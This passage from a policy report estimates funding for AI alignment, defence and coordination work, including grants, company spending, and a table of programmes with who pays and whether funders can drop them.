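Funding for alignment through the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI totals £86 million. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a 2025 call for proposals. Together these come to about $155 million over several years.

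DARPA's prizes, Anthropic's credits and donations, and the British resilience grants provide about $140 million for defence. The total would rise to nearly $400 million if the OpenAI Foundation gave a quarter of its $1 billion to resilience, but that share is a guess.

The best way to estimate spending on coordination is to count the people working on it. If the 50 or so specialists in verification cost $300,000 each a year, the field costs about $15 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute receives about £66 million a year, and Winter and Bullock put its funding at roughly ten times that of its US counterpart. The UK institute's tests of AI models would help regulators, but much of its work concerns alignment and cyber-defence, so counting its whole budget as coordination would greatly overstate what the world spends on preparing for an agreement.

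Counting company spending would change the funding estimate most, but no developer publishes what it spends on alignment. If the leading companies employ 500 alignment researchers at a full cost of $1 million each per year, they spend $500 million a year, several times the total from outside grants. Those researchers also use more computing power than any charity can provide.

Funding is uneven across the routes. Alignment and defence each receive hundreds of millions of dollars if company spending and the OpenAI Foundation's plans are included, while verification gets perhaps $15 million. Still, no one has chosen a favourite route and given it nearly everything. Outside funders are mostly seeding, but the seed funding for verification may be too small to reach the minimum effective scale, and hardly anyone has set aside follow-on money. The OpenAI Foundation's unspent pledge is the nearest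 thing to a reserve, but the foundation can spend all of it on medicine.

| Programme | Who pays and how much | What exercising it would mean | Can the funder drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: capacity to regulate | Taxpayers, about £66 million a year in Britain and a tenth of that in the United States | Binding rules for AI companies | Executive measures easily, laws with difficulty |
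| Coordination: tools to check a halt or slowdown | Mostly charities, perhaps $15 million a year | Inspections, chip controls and limits on training | Yes, but the few experts would disperse |
| Coordination: US–China talks | Both governments, mainly officials' time | A slowdown that each side can check | Yes, either side can leave overnight |
| Alignment: Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies and charities, £27 million | Much larger grants for methods that work | Yes, a second round is unlikely in 2026 |
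| Alignment: Safeguarded AI | British taxpayers, £59 million | Gatekeepers for AI in critical services | Yes, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award in 2025 |
| Defence: finding and fixing software flaws | DARPA, $29.5 million in prizes, and Anthropic, up to $104 million | Repairing and rewriting software nationwide | Yes, though the published tools remain |
| Defence: vaccines, medicines and stockpiles | US taxpayers, about $2.8 billion a year | Emergency production and distribution | Yes, but skills and factories take years to rebuild |
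| Defence: OpenAI Foundation | Part of at least $1 billion in a year, from a $25 billion pledge | Spending far more of the pledge on resilience | Yes, the pledge has no timetable |
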